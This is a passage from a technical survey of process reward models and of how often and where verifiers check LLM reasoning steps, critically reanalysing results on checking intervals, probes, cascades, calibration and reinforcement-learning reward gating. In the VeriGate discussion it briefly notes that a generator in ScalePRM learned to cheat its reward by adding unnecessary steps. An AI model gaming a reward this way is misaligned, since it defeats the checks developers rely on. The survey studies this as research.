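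### Intervals with a perfect verifier

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to test the rework formula from the section on compute. Each task was a chain of 16 calculations on numbers of up to 16 digits, and each calculation used the previous result. The model made errors in about 4.9% of steps. Without checks, it finished 51 of 100 chains correctly.

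A program then checked each segment without error, and the model redid any segment that failed. The team counted each check as equal to 1, 4 or 16 calculation steps. For these three settings, the best of the tested intervals according to the formula were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, and the measurements agreed in all three cases. When a check counted as 16 steps, though, the formula's values for intervals of 8 and 16 steps were within 1% of each other.

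These predictions assume that a check costs the same however long the segment is. If it costs c for every step it covers, and p is the chance of an error in a step, the expected cost per step is

$$\frac{1+c}{(1-p)^g}$$

This is lowest at g = 1, so checking less often only adds rework. A PRM that reads each new token once comes close to this case. If such a PRM made no mistakes and calling it caused no extra delay, it should check every step. The good results for longer intervals in mathematics must therefore have other causes, most likely less text to generate and fewer chances for the verifier to make a mistake.

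### A large verifier used rarely or a small one used often

Longer intervals free some compute for a larger verifier. Chen and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter verifier at g = 2 gave higher accuracy than a 1.5-billion-parameter one at g = 1 when budgets were high, but lower accuracy when budgets were low. Their low estimate of verifier compute may also account for part of the larger verifier's lead at high budgets.

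They also found that using the saved compute for a larger verifier worked better than using it for more alternatives per branch. The choice between a larger verifier and a larger generator depended on the search method. With DVTS, a small generator and a large verifier generally did better as the number of samples grew. With beam search, a large generator and a small verifier did consistently better, by a clear margin. This may be because DVTS produces more varied solutions, which gives a good verifier more to choose from.

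Enlarging a verifier also helps less as it grows. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained PRMs of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose quickly with size at first, then more slowly. The step from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters is near the lower end of that range, so the gain from it doesn't reliably predict the gain from still larger verifiers. A 72-billion-parameter PRM needs about ten times as much compute per token as a 7-billion one. Running it less often won't offset the extra compute if it still has to read every new token.

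### Do larger budgets favour more checks?

Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, argue that checks should be more frequent when the compute budget is larger, whereas Chen and colleagues found that larger budgets made longer intervals between checks more competitive. In their framework, GRACE, Krasniqi and colleagues assume that more checks per solution make the verifier more accurate, but the extra checks leave enough compute for fewer solutions. From this trade-off they derive a threshold budget above which frequent checking works better, and they say that the threshold is lower for hard problems.

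Their experiment on MATH-500 compares an ORM in best-of-N with a PRM in beam search. N is the number of candidates.

| Method | Easy, N = 4 | Hard, N = 4 | Easy, N = 32 | Hard, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with an ORM | 88.3% | 41.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% |
| Beam search with a PRM | 85.7% | 43.8% | 87.4% | 63.1% |

Krasniqi and colleagues write that the PRM wins at both difficulty levels when the budget is high, but in their results the ORM still leads on easy problems, by 89.7% to 87.4%. The larger budget clearly favoured the PRM only on hard problems, where its lead grew from 2.6 to 7.7 points. The two verifiers were also different models, so some of the gap may come from their quality rather than how often they checked.

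The theory has more serious problems. It gives the probability of returning a correct answer as

$$F = 1-(1-\delta)^N(1-P_{\text{sel}})$$

Here δ is the chance that a single solution is correct, and P_sel is the chance that the verifier picks a correct one. Success requires both a correct solution and a correct choice, but the formula requires only one of them. With δ = 0.3 and ten solutions, it gives a 97% success rate even if the verifier never picks a correct solution.

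The threshold also falls as δ rises, so fine checking should become worthwhile sooner on easy problems. This contradicts both the paper's claim and its experimental result. The mistake seems to come from calling δ "difficulty" when a high value means an easy problem.

GRACE also includes an algorithm that estimates each problem's difficulty and chooses how finely to check. It scored 78.5% on MATH-500, against 76.1% for beam search. On AIME it led 36.7% to 33.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30. As written, the algorithm scores only finished solutions, so it can't stop a bad attempt early.

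The assumption that finer checks are more accurate failed in at least one direct test. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured how well a 7-billion-parameter PRM's scores matched the correctness of the final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Across 23 sets of mathematics problems, beam search averaged 71.9% and best-of-8 averaged 72.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, but beam search generated considerably more text.

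*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of a larger budget when the verifier is less reliable. Its PRM was trained on data from MATH but not from the other four benchmarks. The table shows accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter generator. The weighted vote samples 25 complete solutions, while the beam search keeps five partial solutions and generates five candidate continuations of each.

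| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unchecked answer | 70.6% | 33.6% | 56.0% | 35.1% | 44.2% |
| Vote weighted by the PRM | 80.5% | 43.6% | 67.0% | 49.8% | 56.2% |
| Beam search, PRM at every step | 77.4% | 38.5% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 38.0% |

On the three benchmarks outside mathematics, checking every step gave worse results than not checking at all, even though the team estimated that it took about 160 times as much compute on MATH problems. In a separate test, they increased the number of kept solutions and the number of candidates together. Beam search stayed competitive on MATH, but its accuracy began to fall at about five of each on OlympiadBench and three of each on ScienceQA. With more steps to choose from, a search that always keeps the highest-scoring ones is more likely to find a bad step that the verifier overrates.

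The choice of score also matters, because a step that restates the problem can be correct without bringing the solution any closer. When Fadeeva and colleagues ranked partial solutions by their estimated chance of success instead of by correctness, beam search rose from 44.8% to 64.8% on ScienceQA. Their own method combines both scores and accepts each step with a probability that rises with its score. It averaged 63.1% over the five benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for the weighted vote.

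On MATH, the results of Chen and colleagues and of GRACE conflict less than they seem to, because both show step checks gaining on a single final check as the budget grows, at least on part of the benchmark. In Chen and colleagues' table, beam search trails best-of-N by 0.6 points with 64 samples but leads by 1.9 with 128 and 1.6 with 256. They add that checking every two to four steps can do better than checking every step or only at the end. Chen, Wang and colleagues likewise found that beam search beat best-of-N with many samples, while best-of-N did better under short time limits. With more compute, frequent checks become worthwhile if the verifier is reliable on the problems at hand, but can become harmful if it isn't.

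### Why difficulty has mixed effects

Harder problems in MATH required more frequent checks, but this pattern did not extend to AIME, which is harder still. For each of MATH's five difficulty levels, Chen and colleagues looked for the longest interval between checks that kept at least 95% of the accuracy at g = 1. This interval got shorter as problems got harder, and at the top two levels it was often one or two steps when compute was limited. On AIME, all three generators tended to do better with intervals above one at medium and high compute budgets, sometimes with an interval of four.

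The two findings may differ partly because they come from different budgets, and partly because difficulty affects both models. The generator makes more errors on harder problems, which makes checks more useful, but the verifier's scores may also become less reliable. On the harder MATH problems, the increase in errors seems to matter more, because verifiers usually train on similar material. Cinquin and colleagues found that their PRM's scores matched correctness better on GSM8K and MATH, its training benchmarks, than on other problem sets.

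An unreliable verifier also does more damage when it checks more often, because each check is another chance to reject sound work. Chen and colleagues suggest that the AIME result may be due to unreliable scores and to the broader exploration that longer intervals allow. Small differences between intervals could also be due to chance, since there were only 90 problems.

Frequent checks can work well outside mathematics if the verifier is reliable. *interwhen* (2026) describes a framework that uses programs to check a model's reasoning while it works and sends feedback when they find an error. With the same checking programs and up to four attempts, it solved 97.9% of maze problems, compared with 88.8% when the programs checked only finished answers. On a code-writing benchmark, the figures were 76.5% and 64.0%.

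These tasks had rules that a program could check, and the experiments compared checking during reasoning only with checking at the end, not with intervals in between. The tests that varied a learned verifier's checking interval covered only mathematics and used generators with at most 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also tuned their intervals on problems from the same benchmark as the test, so a developer with different questions would need to tune them again. They did not test generative verifiers, where the interval affects delay most because each check is long.

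Their search also uses the same checking interval throughout a solution, which they describe as its key limitation. A solution may contain ten routine lines of algebra and one risky step, and the search checks both equally often.

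## Experiments on choosing which steps to check

To check only the risky steps, a system needs a signal that identifies them with much less computation than the check itself. This signal can come from the generator's word choices, its internal activations, or a verifier's estimate of its own reliability. Duan and colleagues' ActPRM used a verifier's estimate to decide which solutions to label. The experiments below use such signals to decide where to branch, when to call a larger verifier and when to stop.

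### Entropy at the start of a step

When a model begins a step, it gives every possible first token a probability. The entropy of these probabilities measures how undecided the model is:

$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log p(y)$$

If the model gives "Then" a probability of 97% and three other words 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. If all four words are equally likely, it is 1.39.

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, use this number to decide when to steer a reasoning model. At a high-entropy step, their system writes several versions of the step, including the model's own continuation and others that open with a phrase that pushes the reasoning forward or sums it up. Without using a separate verifier, the system keeps the version with the best combination of two scores. The first is how probable the text is under the model. The second is how much the model's predictions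 change between its early and final layers, which the team treats as a sign of deeper reasoning.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 74.5% to 75.8%, and the reasoning was half as long. Little of this improvement came from the entropy rule, since intervening at every step gave 75.4% accuracy and cut the reasoning to 48% of its original length. The rule's main benefit should be fewer branches, because each intervention generates several candidate steps and keeps only one. The length of the final reasoning doesn't include the discarded steps.

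Yang and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text. In a 13-step solution to one MATH problem, the later steps drew mostly on steps 2 and 9. The team estimates that writing only steps 2, 9 and 13 would have saved 75% of the computation. A system can't use attention from later steps to decide whether to check a step it has just written, because those later steps don't exist yet. This information is better suited to training, where developers have complete solutions and can start new rollouts from the steps that mattered most.

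High entropy means that a model assigns substantial probability to more than one next token, which doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake. Entropy can be high when the choice is between "Then" and "So" and either would do, and a model can make a wrong calculation with low entropy.

### Comparing the signals on the same steps

In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) tested how well different signals identify wrong steps. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, solved problems from three mathematics, three planning and two question-answering datasets. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, labelled every step with access to the reference answers.

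The score is the area under the precision–recall curve. It is 1 if a method ranks every wrong step above every right one, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of steps that are wrong. Averages are over the problem sets:

| Signal | Mathematics | Planning and questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Asking the generator whether the step is true | 0.132 | 0.404 | 0.302 |
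| Entropy of the generator's tokens | 0.173 | 0.390 | 0.309 |
| Probability of the step's text | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7 billion parameters | 0.311 | 0.536 | 0.451 |
| Best PRM tested, 7 billion | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| ReProbe, from attention and token scores | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| ReProbe, from hidden states | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

Entropy did only slightly better than chance. This measure covers the whole step, whereas Yang and colleagues used the entropy of the first token only, but the result suggests that raw uncertainty is a poor guide to errors. The generator's activations contain much more information, but extracting it requires a trained network.

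### How ReProbe works

Like the probe that Kim and colleagues timed, ReProbe reads a generator's internal state without changing it. It has fewer than 10 million parameters, while the PRMs in the comparison are up to 810 times larger.

The better version uses the generator's hidden states for each token in a step, which are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It compresses them and passes them through one transformer layer, so that the tokens in the step can influence one another. It then averages the results over the step and feeds the average to a two-layer classifier, which estimates the probability that the step is correct. The other version uses the attention weights on the five preceding tokens and the scores of the most likely next tokens.

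To train the probes, Ni and colleagues had the generator write three solutions to each of about 10,800 problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the generator then labelled the steps. Probes trained on the generator's own labels did slightly better overall at finding errors, so a larger judge may not be necessary. Ni and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need verifiable final answers, but in their experiments both judges saw the reference answer.

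The paper puts the labelling cost at about $200 per model in two places, but its limitations section gives a cost of over $2,000 for labelling with DeepSeek-R1. At about six steps per solution, these figures work out to between a tenth of a cent and one cent per step. Training the hidden-state version took four hours on one graphics processor, and the other version took 32 hours because it couldn't use the fastest attention code.

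Verifiers that found errors well did not always lead to better answers. The next table gives average accuracy when each verifier guided a beam search that kept five solutions and generated five candidates from each.

| Verifier | Average accuracy in beam search |
|---|---|
| Two strongest PRMs | 71.6% and 70.7% |
| ReProbe, attention and token scores, self-labelled | 75.5% |
| ReProbe, attention and token scores, labelled by DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% |
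| ReProbe, hidden states, self-labelled | 73.2% |
| ReProbe, hidden states, labelled by DeepSeek-R1 | 76.6% |

Three of the four probes beat both PRMs, but the probes differ from each other by more than their typical lead over the PRMs. In best-of-10, the probes averaged between 61.9% and 62.8%, compared with 61.5% for the best PRMs and 59.8% for a single answer.

The advantage shrank when models reasoned in their usual long form instead of in short numbered steps. Ni and colleagues trained new probes for the long form, counting each sentence as a step. With a 32-billion-parameter generator, the probe scored 0.585 at finding errors and the best PRM scored 0.613. With a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, using the probe to choose the best of ten answers gave an average accuracy of 60.6%. Choosing the most probable text gave the same accuracy, and using the best PRM gave 63.0%.

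The probe's speed advantage is also smaller than its size suggests. It scored 500 MATH solutions in 13 seconds, while the two strongest PRMs took 34 and 37 seconds. It was therefore less than three times as fast, although those PRMs have over 700 times as many parameters. Part of the probe's time goes into collecting the hidden states. Slower PRMs took up to about eight minutes, which the team attributes partly to how their developers wrote the code.

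A probe requires access to the generator's internal states, and each generator generally needs its own probe. A PRM can score text from any generator.

### Sending only the doubtful steps to a PRM

In an appendix, Ni and colleagues combine the two verifiers in a cascade. The probe scores every step. If its uncertainty score is above a threshold t, a 7-billion-parameter PRM scores the step, and otherwise the probe's score stands. The full results, again as areas under the precision–recall curve, are:

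| Verifier | MATH | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0.514 | 0.260 |
| PRM alone | 0.585 | 0.301 |
| Cascade, t = 0.1 | 0.601 | 0.303 |
| Cascade, t = 0.2 | 0.590 | 0.273 |
| Cascade, t = 0.3 | 0.585 | 0.234 |

On MATH, the cascade at t = 0.3 matched the PRM and skipped about 56% of its evaluations. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate-level proofs, the same threshold scored lower than either verifier alone. Matching the PRM there required t = 0.1, which skipped only 31%. The best threshold therefore depends on the problems, and a developer cannot find it without labelled steps.

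Both sets count as in domain because the probe and the PRM were trained on mathematics. The cascade has no results for planning or general questions. The probe was the better verifier on those tasks, so sending the steps it was uncertain about to a mathematics PRM might make the scores worse.

One likely reason for the drop on ProofNet is that the cascade mixes two scales. A probe score of 0.25 and a PRM score of 0.25 may not mean the same risk, so a ranking that contains both can put steps in the wrong order. A simple model that received both scores for every step did better than the cascade on both sets, at 0.613 and 0.318, but it saves no computation. The labels are also noisy. On a sample of 193 ProofNet steps, DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with human labels 13% of the time, and only about 18% of the steps in the test were wrong.

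If the PRM's time fell in proportion to the steps skipped, skipping 56% of evaluations would save only about a fifth of the time, because the probe also takes time to run. By the timings above, the probe takes 13 seconds for 500 solutions and the PRM takes 37, so the cascade would take about 29 seconds.

Even that is optimistic for finished solutions, because a PRM has to read everything before the step it scores. Suppose a solution has six steps and each has a 44% chance of needing the PRM. The PRM has to read through the last doubtful step, which means 4.8 of the six steps on average. The cascade would take about 42 seconds, longer than the PRM alone. The cascade should save much more time with a generative verifier, which writes a new analysis for each step it checks.

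### PRMs that expect too much success

A PRM's own score can also show where more work is needed, if the score is accurate. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a chance C of at least one success is:

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With C = 99%, this gives 7 attempts for p = 0.5 and 44 for p = 0.1. If the PRM outputs 0.5 when the true value is 0.1, the system stops after 7 attempts, and the chance that at least one is right is 52% instead of 99%.

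Park, Greenewald and colleagues found in *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) that PRMs regularly make this mistake, especially with weak generators and hard problems. This is partly unavoidable, because a PRM isn't given information about which generator will finish the solution. A weak model can have almost no chance of completing a partial solution that a strong model would complete easily.

Their remedy is to retrain the PRM's output layer for each generator. To estimate the true success rates, they ran rollouts from partial solutions to 500 MATH problems. The new layer predicts several quantiles of the success rate instead of a single value. For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. If the training works, the true rate is above this prediction about 90% of the time, so it is a cautious basis for choosing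 N.

For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME problems, the average gap between predicted and actual success fell from 51 percentage points to 7. But some of these improvements are easy to achieve, since the smallest generator solved 0.4% of the AIME problems and a verifier that always predicted failure would have been almost perfectly calibrated for it.

Park and colleagues then used the predictions to set the number of attempts, up to 64 per problem. With the original PRM, the system made about one attempt at almost every problem, so it gained nothing over a single answer. With the calibrated PRM, it used 23% to 64% of the full budget on MATH-500, depending on the generator, and its accuracy was 0.7 to 2.2 points lower than with all 64 attempts. On AIME it used at least 91% of the budget, so it saved little on hard problems.

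The same rule can set the number of candidates at each step of a beam search. On MATH-500, one version used 37% to 99% of the fixed budget. Accuracy changed by less than 1.3 points for the four ordinary generators, but rose from 70.2% to 85.4% for one reasoning model and from 82.8% to 87.4% for the other. The smaller budget may have helped because the search had fewer overrated steps to choose from.

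### PRMs that report their reliability

Calibration corrects a verifier after training. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a PRM to report from the start how far its score can be trusted. For each step, their BetaPRM outputs a Beta distribution over the chance of success. The mean μ is the usual score, and the concentration κ says how tightly the distribution is packed around it. The standard deviation is:

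$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

With a mean of 0.8, a concentration of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.18, and a concentration of 99 gives 0.04.

The training data are rollout counts, such as 2 successes in 16. An ordinary PRM learns to predict 2/16 as the exact success rate, although another 16 rollouts could easily give a different count. BetaPRM learns to predict a distribution over success rates that makes the observed count likely. Suppose the predicted mean is 0.5. With very high confidence, a count of 8 has a probability of 20% and a count of 2 has a probability of 0.2%. If the distribution makes every success rate equally likely, each count has a probability of 5.9%. High confidence therefore gives a better training score when the mean is right and a much worse one when it is wrong. Adding a penalty for high confidence when the mean disagrees with the count raised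 accuracy by about one point.

Li and colleagues use these estimates to decide when best-of-16 can stop early. The system writes solutions in batches and gives each one a score S, the average of its step means minus a penalty for uncertainty. It also calculates U, the average standard deviation of the steps. It stops when the low estimate for the best solution is above the high estimate for every other:

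$$S(y^*) - c\,U(y^*) > \max_{y\neq y^*}\left[S(y) + c\,U(y)\right]$$

If c = 1 and the leading solution has S = 0.85 and U = 0.03, its low estimate is 0.82. A rival with S = 0.72 and U = 0.05 has a high estimate of 0.77, which is below 0.82, so the system stops. If the rival's U is 0.12 instead, its high estimate is 0.84, so the system continues.

To continue, the system selects a step from the rival with the highest upper estimate. It chooses the first step with a poor cautious score or, if there is none, the most uncertain step. It then keeps everything before that step and writes new continuations from there.

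The team tested the method on problems that combine text and images, with an 8-billion-parameter generator. The bracketed percentages in the table show generated tokens relative to writing all 16 solutions. With the ordinary PRM, early stopping depends only on the size of the lead, and rewriting starts from the step with the lowest score.

| Verifier and method | MathVision | OlympiadBench | MathVerse | MathVista |
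|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM, all 16 | 21.4% | 11.3% | 42.8% | 57.6% |
| Ordinary PRM, early stopping | 21.4% (53%) | 14.7% (46%) | 43.0% (60%) | 58.8% (64%) |
| BetaPRM, all 16 | 25.0% | 15.3% | 44.5% | 60.9% |
| BetaPRM, early stopping | 26.3% (70%) | 16.7% (83%) | 45.6% (66%) | 62.2% (70%) |

With BetaPRM, early stopping cut token use by 17% to 34% and raised accuracy by one to two points. A second version built on a different model gave similar results. Without the stopping rule, accuracy was the same as or lower than with all 16 solutions, again probably because the PRM overrated some of the extra candidates.

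In the first two rows, the ordinary PRM saved more tokens than BetaPRM and lost no accuracy, with each compared to its own results on all 16 solutions. This suggests that saving tokens without losing accuracy doesn't depend on the learned reliability, contrary to what Li and colleagues argue. BetaPRM mainly improves selection, since it was more accurate than the ordinary PRM with or without early stopping. It wasn't better at finding individual errors, as the two versions scored 61.0 and 61.5 on a test with human step labels.

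### Step rewards only when every answer is wrong

During reinforcement learning, trainers can use the outcome check to decide when to give step feedback. In GRPO, a common training method, the generator writes a group of solutions to each problem and learns from how each solution's reward differs from the group average. If every solution fails, the rewards are all the same and the generator has nothing to learn from. With groups of eight, for example, this happens 66% of the time on a problem that the generator solves in 5% of its attempts.

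*VeriGate* uses a PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the answer checker alone sets the rewards, and if all the answers are right, the PRM isn't needed. When the PRM is used, it scores every step. Each step is credited with its own score plus those of all later steps, and the generator learns from how that sum compares with the group's average.

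The paper presents the gate as a way to limit cheating, but the gate also limits how often the PRM has to run. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter generator got no right answers on 46% of the MATH problems, so the PRM could skip the other 54%. On DAPO-MATH, a harder set, the generator got no right answers on 83% of the problems, so the PRM could skip only 17%.

The next table gives the average accuracy of that generator on six benchmarks after training with different rewards.

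| Reward | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker only | 24.8% | |
| PRM scores multiplied into one reward per solution | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| PRM scores for each step (VeriGate) | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Unrestricted PRM rewards made the generator worse than answer checks alone, whether the feedback was attached to steps or to whole solutions. With the gate, both forms did better than answer checks. Choosing when to use the PRM mattered more than which form its feedback took. The gain over answer checks was 3.0 points, and 1.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter generator. The paper's figures of about 20% and 12% are averages of the relative changes. One small competition set, AMC, accounts for two of the 3.0 points.

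The gate's design also has a weakness, because it uses the PRM on problems that the generator can't solve, where PRMs are least reliable. As evidence, *VeriGate* reports that the PRM's scores matched the correctness of the answers reasonably well on MATH-500, but that many correct solutions on DAPO-MATH got low scores.

VeriGate's method of adding up scores could also reward length. Suppose one failed solution has four steps, another has eight, and the PRM gives every step 0.5. The first step of the short solution gets a credit of 2 and that of the long one gets 4, although the PRM rated them equally. The paper proves that shifting or rescaling all the credits for a problem by the same amount has no effect on training, but that proof doesn't cover differences in length. The risk is realistic, because the generator in *ScalePRM* learned to cheat by adding unnecessary steps.

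### Errors that the verifier accepts

A selective system saves effort by accepting whatever its selection rule passes without further checks. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measures how often such a rule passes wrong answers. In the paper's cascade, a small model answers every question, a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and a stronger model replaces the rejected ones. The researchers used correct answers, which the verifier could not see, to count the wrong answers it accepted.

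They first kept the verifier fixed, using OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, and varied the model that answered GSM8K problems. The blind-spot rate was 0.12 with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.55 with a 14-billion-parameter model, and it was about the same for all sizes from 7 to 32 billion. They attribute the rise to stronger models making subtler mistakes. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes in total, so users don't necessarily see more errors, but a verifier tested on one generator can be much less effective on another.

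On hard MATH problems, replacing the gpt-4o-mini verifier with gpt-4.1, a better one, cut the blind-spot rate from 0.42 to about 0.05. But gpt-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers, though only 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues conclude that a fixed verifier can't achieve both low error and low cost.

The figures support a weaker conclusion, because even a perfect verifier would have rejected 39% of the answers. Most of the rejections therefore came from the model's frequent errors. The verifier's own mistakes added about nine percentage points, or roughly 15% of the correct answers.

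The most serious finding is that an operator without answer keys can greatly underestimate the error rate. The operator can estimate it only by running the verifier again on the delivered answers, and the verifier approves the ones it accepted before. In the GSM8K experiment, this estimate stayed near 3%, while the true error rate was about 13% in a cascade whose small model never changed. In another version, the researchers repeatedly trained the small model on corrected versions of its rejected answers. This made the model worse, and the true error rate ranged from 14% to 32% while the estimate hardly moved. The 13% figure is therefore the better one for an ordinary cascade.

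The team's marking method may have inflated the GSM8K results. It required an exact match with the reference answer, and the sample sizes suggest that even the largest model had around 67 of 300 answers marked wrong, or 22%. In *VeriGate*'s experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family got only 8% wrong after reinforcement learning. If some of the answers marked wrong were right but badly formatted, a verifier that accepted them would seem to miss errors when it was correct. This would affect strong models most, because they make the fewest real mistakes. Rajput and colleagues also report that retraining eventually broke the small model's output format. This concern applies less to the MATH results, where the stronger verifiers rejected more than 90% of the answers marked wrong.

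Each training result also comes from a single run, so the exact course of the decline could differ in another run. The blind-spot measurements involved no training, but they used small samples, and the 95% interval for the rate of 0.55 is 0.44 to 0.66.

### From whole answers to steps

Rajput and colleagues tested only whole answers, but a cascade over steps has the same structure. In the cascade of Ni and colleagues, the PRM doesn't check steps that the probe passes. Ni and colleagues don't report how many of those steps are wrong. In their MATH test, the probe passed 56% of the steps, and about 14.5% of all steps were wrong. If 4% of the passed steps were wrong, the probe would let through 15% of all errors, even though 96% of the steps it passed would be correct.

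Checking steps gives a system several chances to detect an error, whereas checking only the whole answer gives it one. But later checks help only if the error shows in later steps. In the class-average problem, a verifier that judges each line separately would pass every line after the mistake, so if it missed the one wrong line, it would not detect the error later.

False alarms also add up across steps. If a verifier's mistakes are independent, it must wrongly reject no more than 1.6% of correct steps to keep its rejection rate for correct ten-step solutions at or below 15%, about the rate calculated above for gpt-4.1.

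Nobody has yet tested whether the blind-spot rate for steps also rises with the generator's ability. A probe might avoid part of the problem, because developers train a new one for each generator. But it relies on the activations of the model that made the mistake, and a mistake made with high confidence may be hard to detect there. Rajput and colleagues warn that a verifier with the same weaknesses as the generator is likely to miss the same errors.

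A simulation tested two remedies on a simple classification task where retraining improved the small model. With one verifier, the error rate levelled off at 25%. Four verifiers with independent blind spots lowered it to 14%, but required four times as many verifier calls. Checking a random 40% of the items against the correct answers and training on the errors lowered the error rate only to 22%, because most of the checks went to items the verifier already judged well.

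Random checks are more useful for measuring errors than for removing them. If 4% of the passed steps are wrong, labelling a random sample of 1,000 passed steps would place the true error rate between about 3% and 5%. The labels have to come from people or another independent source, since the PRM would miss the same errors again.

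## Experiments on rewarding groups of steps

Feedback on groups of steps can cover every step, including those that selective checking would leave unjudged. Researchers use "hierarchical" for three ways of giving such feedback: training a verifier on merged steps as well as single ones, rewarding the generator for each segment of a solution during reinforcement learning, and splitting a long task into sub-tasks that people judge separately. Most of these methods improve the feedback but do little to reduce its amount.

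### Training a verifier on merged steps

*Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called the Hierarchical Reward Model (HRM). An ordinary PRM learns from single steps, while the HRM also learns from every pair of neighbouring steps, so a ten-step solution gives it 19 examples, ten single steps and nine merged pairs. The pairs need no extra labelling because their labels follow from those of the single steps.

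An ordinary PRM penalizes a wrong step even if the next step corrects it. To train their verifier to recognize corrections, Wang and colleagues labelled a pair of steps good if its second step was good, and bad if its second step was wrong or neutral (the third label in Lightman and colleagues' data).

This rule copies the second step's label, so it treats a correction and an unrelated good step the same way. In the class-average problem, a labeller who judged each line by itself would mark line 7 wrong and the arithmetic on the next line right. The merged pair would count as good, although the total was still 20 points too low. Corrections are probably also rare in the training data, because Lightman and colleagues' labellers stopped at the first mistake.

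The merging happens only in training. During search, the HRM scores each step separately, as a PRM does, so it makes as many checks and adds as much delay.

The team trained an ORM, a PRM and an HRM, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on human labels, then used each model to select outputs from a 72-billion-parameter generator. The ORM chose among N finished solutions, while the PRM and the HRM chose among N candidates for each step before the generator wrote the next one.

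| Candidates (N) | ORM | PRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.2% | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| 4 | 67.7% | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 65.5% | 61.1% | 74.4% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 58.8% | 80.0% |
| 24 | 63.3% | 57.7% | 80.0% |

The PRM's results got worse as the number of candidates increased. This fits the earlier finding that more candidates give a search more chances to pick a bad step that the verifier overrates. The HRM's results improved with more candidates, which suggests that it overrates fewer steps.

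All these accuracies are multiples of 1/90, so the test set probably had about 90 problems. The HRM's lead over the PRM would then be 20 problems at N = 24, which is hard to explain by chance, but only two at N = 2. The team didn't test the generator without a verifier, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the HRM raising accuracy and how much from the PRM lowering it.

### More examples from the same search tree

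Wang and colleagues also trained both verifiers without human labels. They used a tree search like the one in OmegaPRM and took success rates as step scores. Their tree had five or six continuations per step and at most seven levels, and building it took about 2,457 GPU-hours.

Their second method, hierarchical node compression, gets more training data from this tree. It picks a step and one of its continuations at random, merges the two into one longer step, and attaches the result one level higher as a new branch. The merged step keeps the continuation's score, so it needs no new rollouts.

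The original step loses a continuation, which can change its score. Suppose its five continuations scored 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.6. If the method moves one of the two that scored 1, the average falls to 0.5. Moving a continuation at random doesn't change the expected score, but it raises the score's variance by a quarter because the average now covers four continuations instead of five. The team regards this noise as useful variety in the training data.

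Compressing the tree took about 30 minutes on ordinary processors. The HRM had about 30% more training examples than the PRM, which raised training time from 84 to 120 GPU-hours. Total GPU-hours, including the tree search, rose by only 1.4%.

The table gives accuracies averaged over ten values of N from 2 to 512. The first three rows use the small test set of about 90 problems.

| Generator | Test problems | PRM | HRM |
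|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion parameters | small set | 41.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72 billion | small set | 49.5% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | small set | 62.3% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | MATH-500 | 62.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | GSM8K | 88.0% | 88.2% |

The 72-billion-parameter model scored below its smaller relative partly because its answers often did not follow the required format. The HRM led by three to five points except on GSM8K, where a strong generator usually needs no more than three steps, leaving few steps to merge. MATH-500 provides the best evidence because it has several times as many problems as the small set.

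These gains are smaller than those with human labels, and merging may not explain all of them. The HRM trained for longer on more examples, and the team didn't train a PRM on the same number of extra single steps for comparison. They also didn't train an HRM on fewer labels. The method makes better use of the labels a developer already has, but nobody has shown that it reduces the number needed.

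*Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a related method with larger groups. A window moves along the solution, and the steps inside it are merged into one step, which takes the label of the last step in the window. The window starts large and shrinks to a single step. At its largest, it can cover the whole solution, which then has one label, as in training an ORM.

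In a seven-step solution where steps 4 and 7 are wrong, a window of four steps gives two groups, 1–4 and 5–7, and both count as bad. A window of three gives the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7. Steps 4–6 count as good because their last step is right, even though step 4 is wrong.

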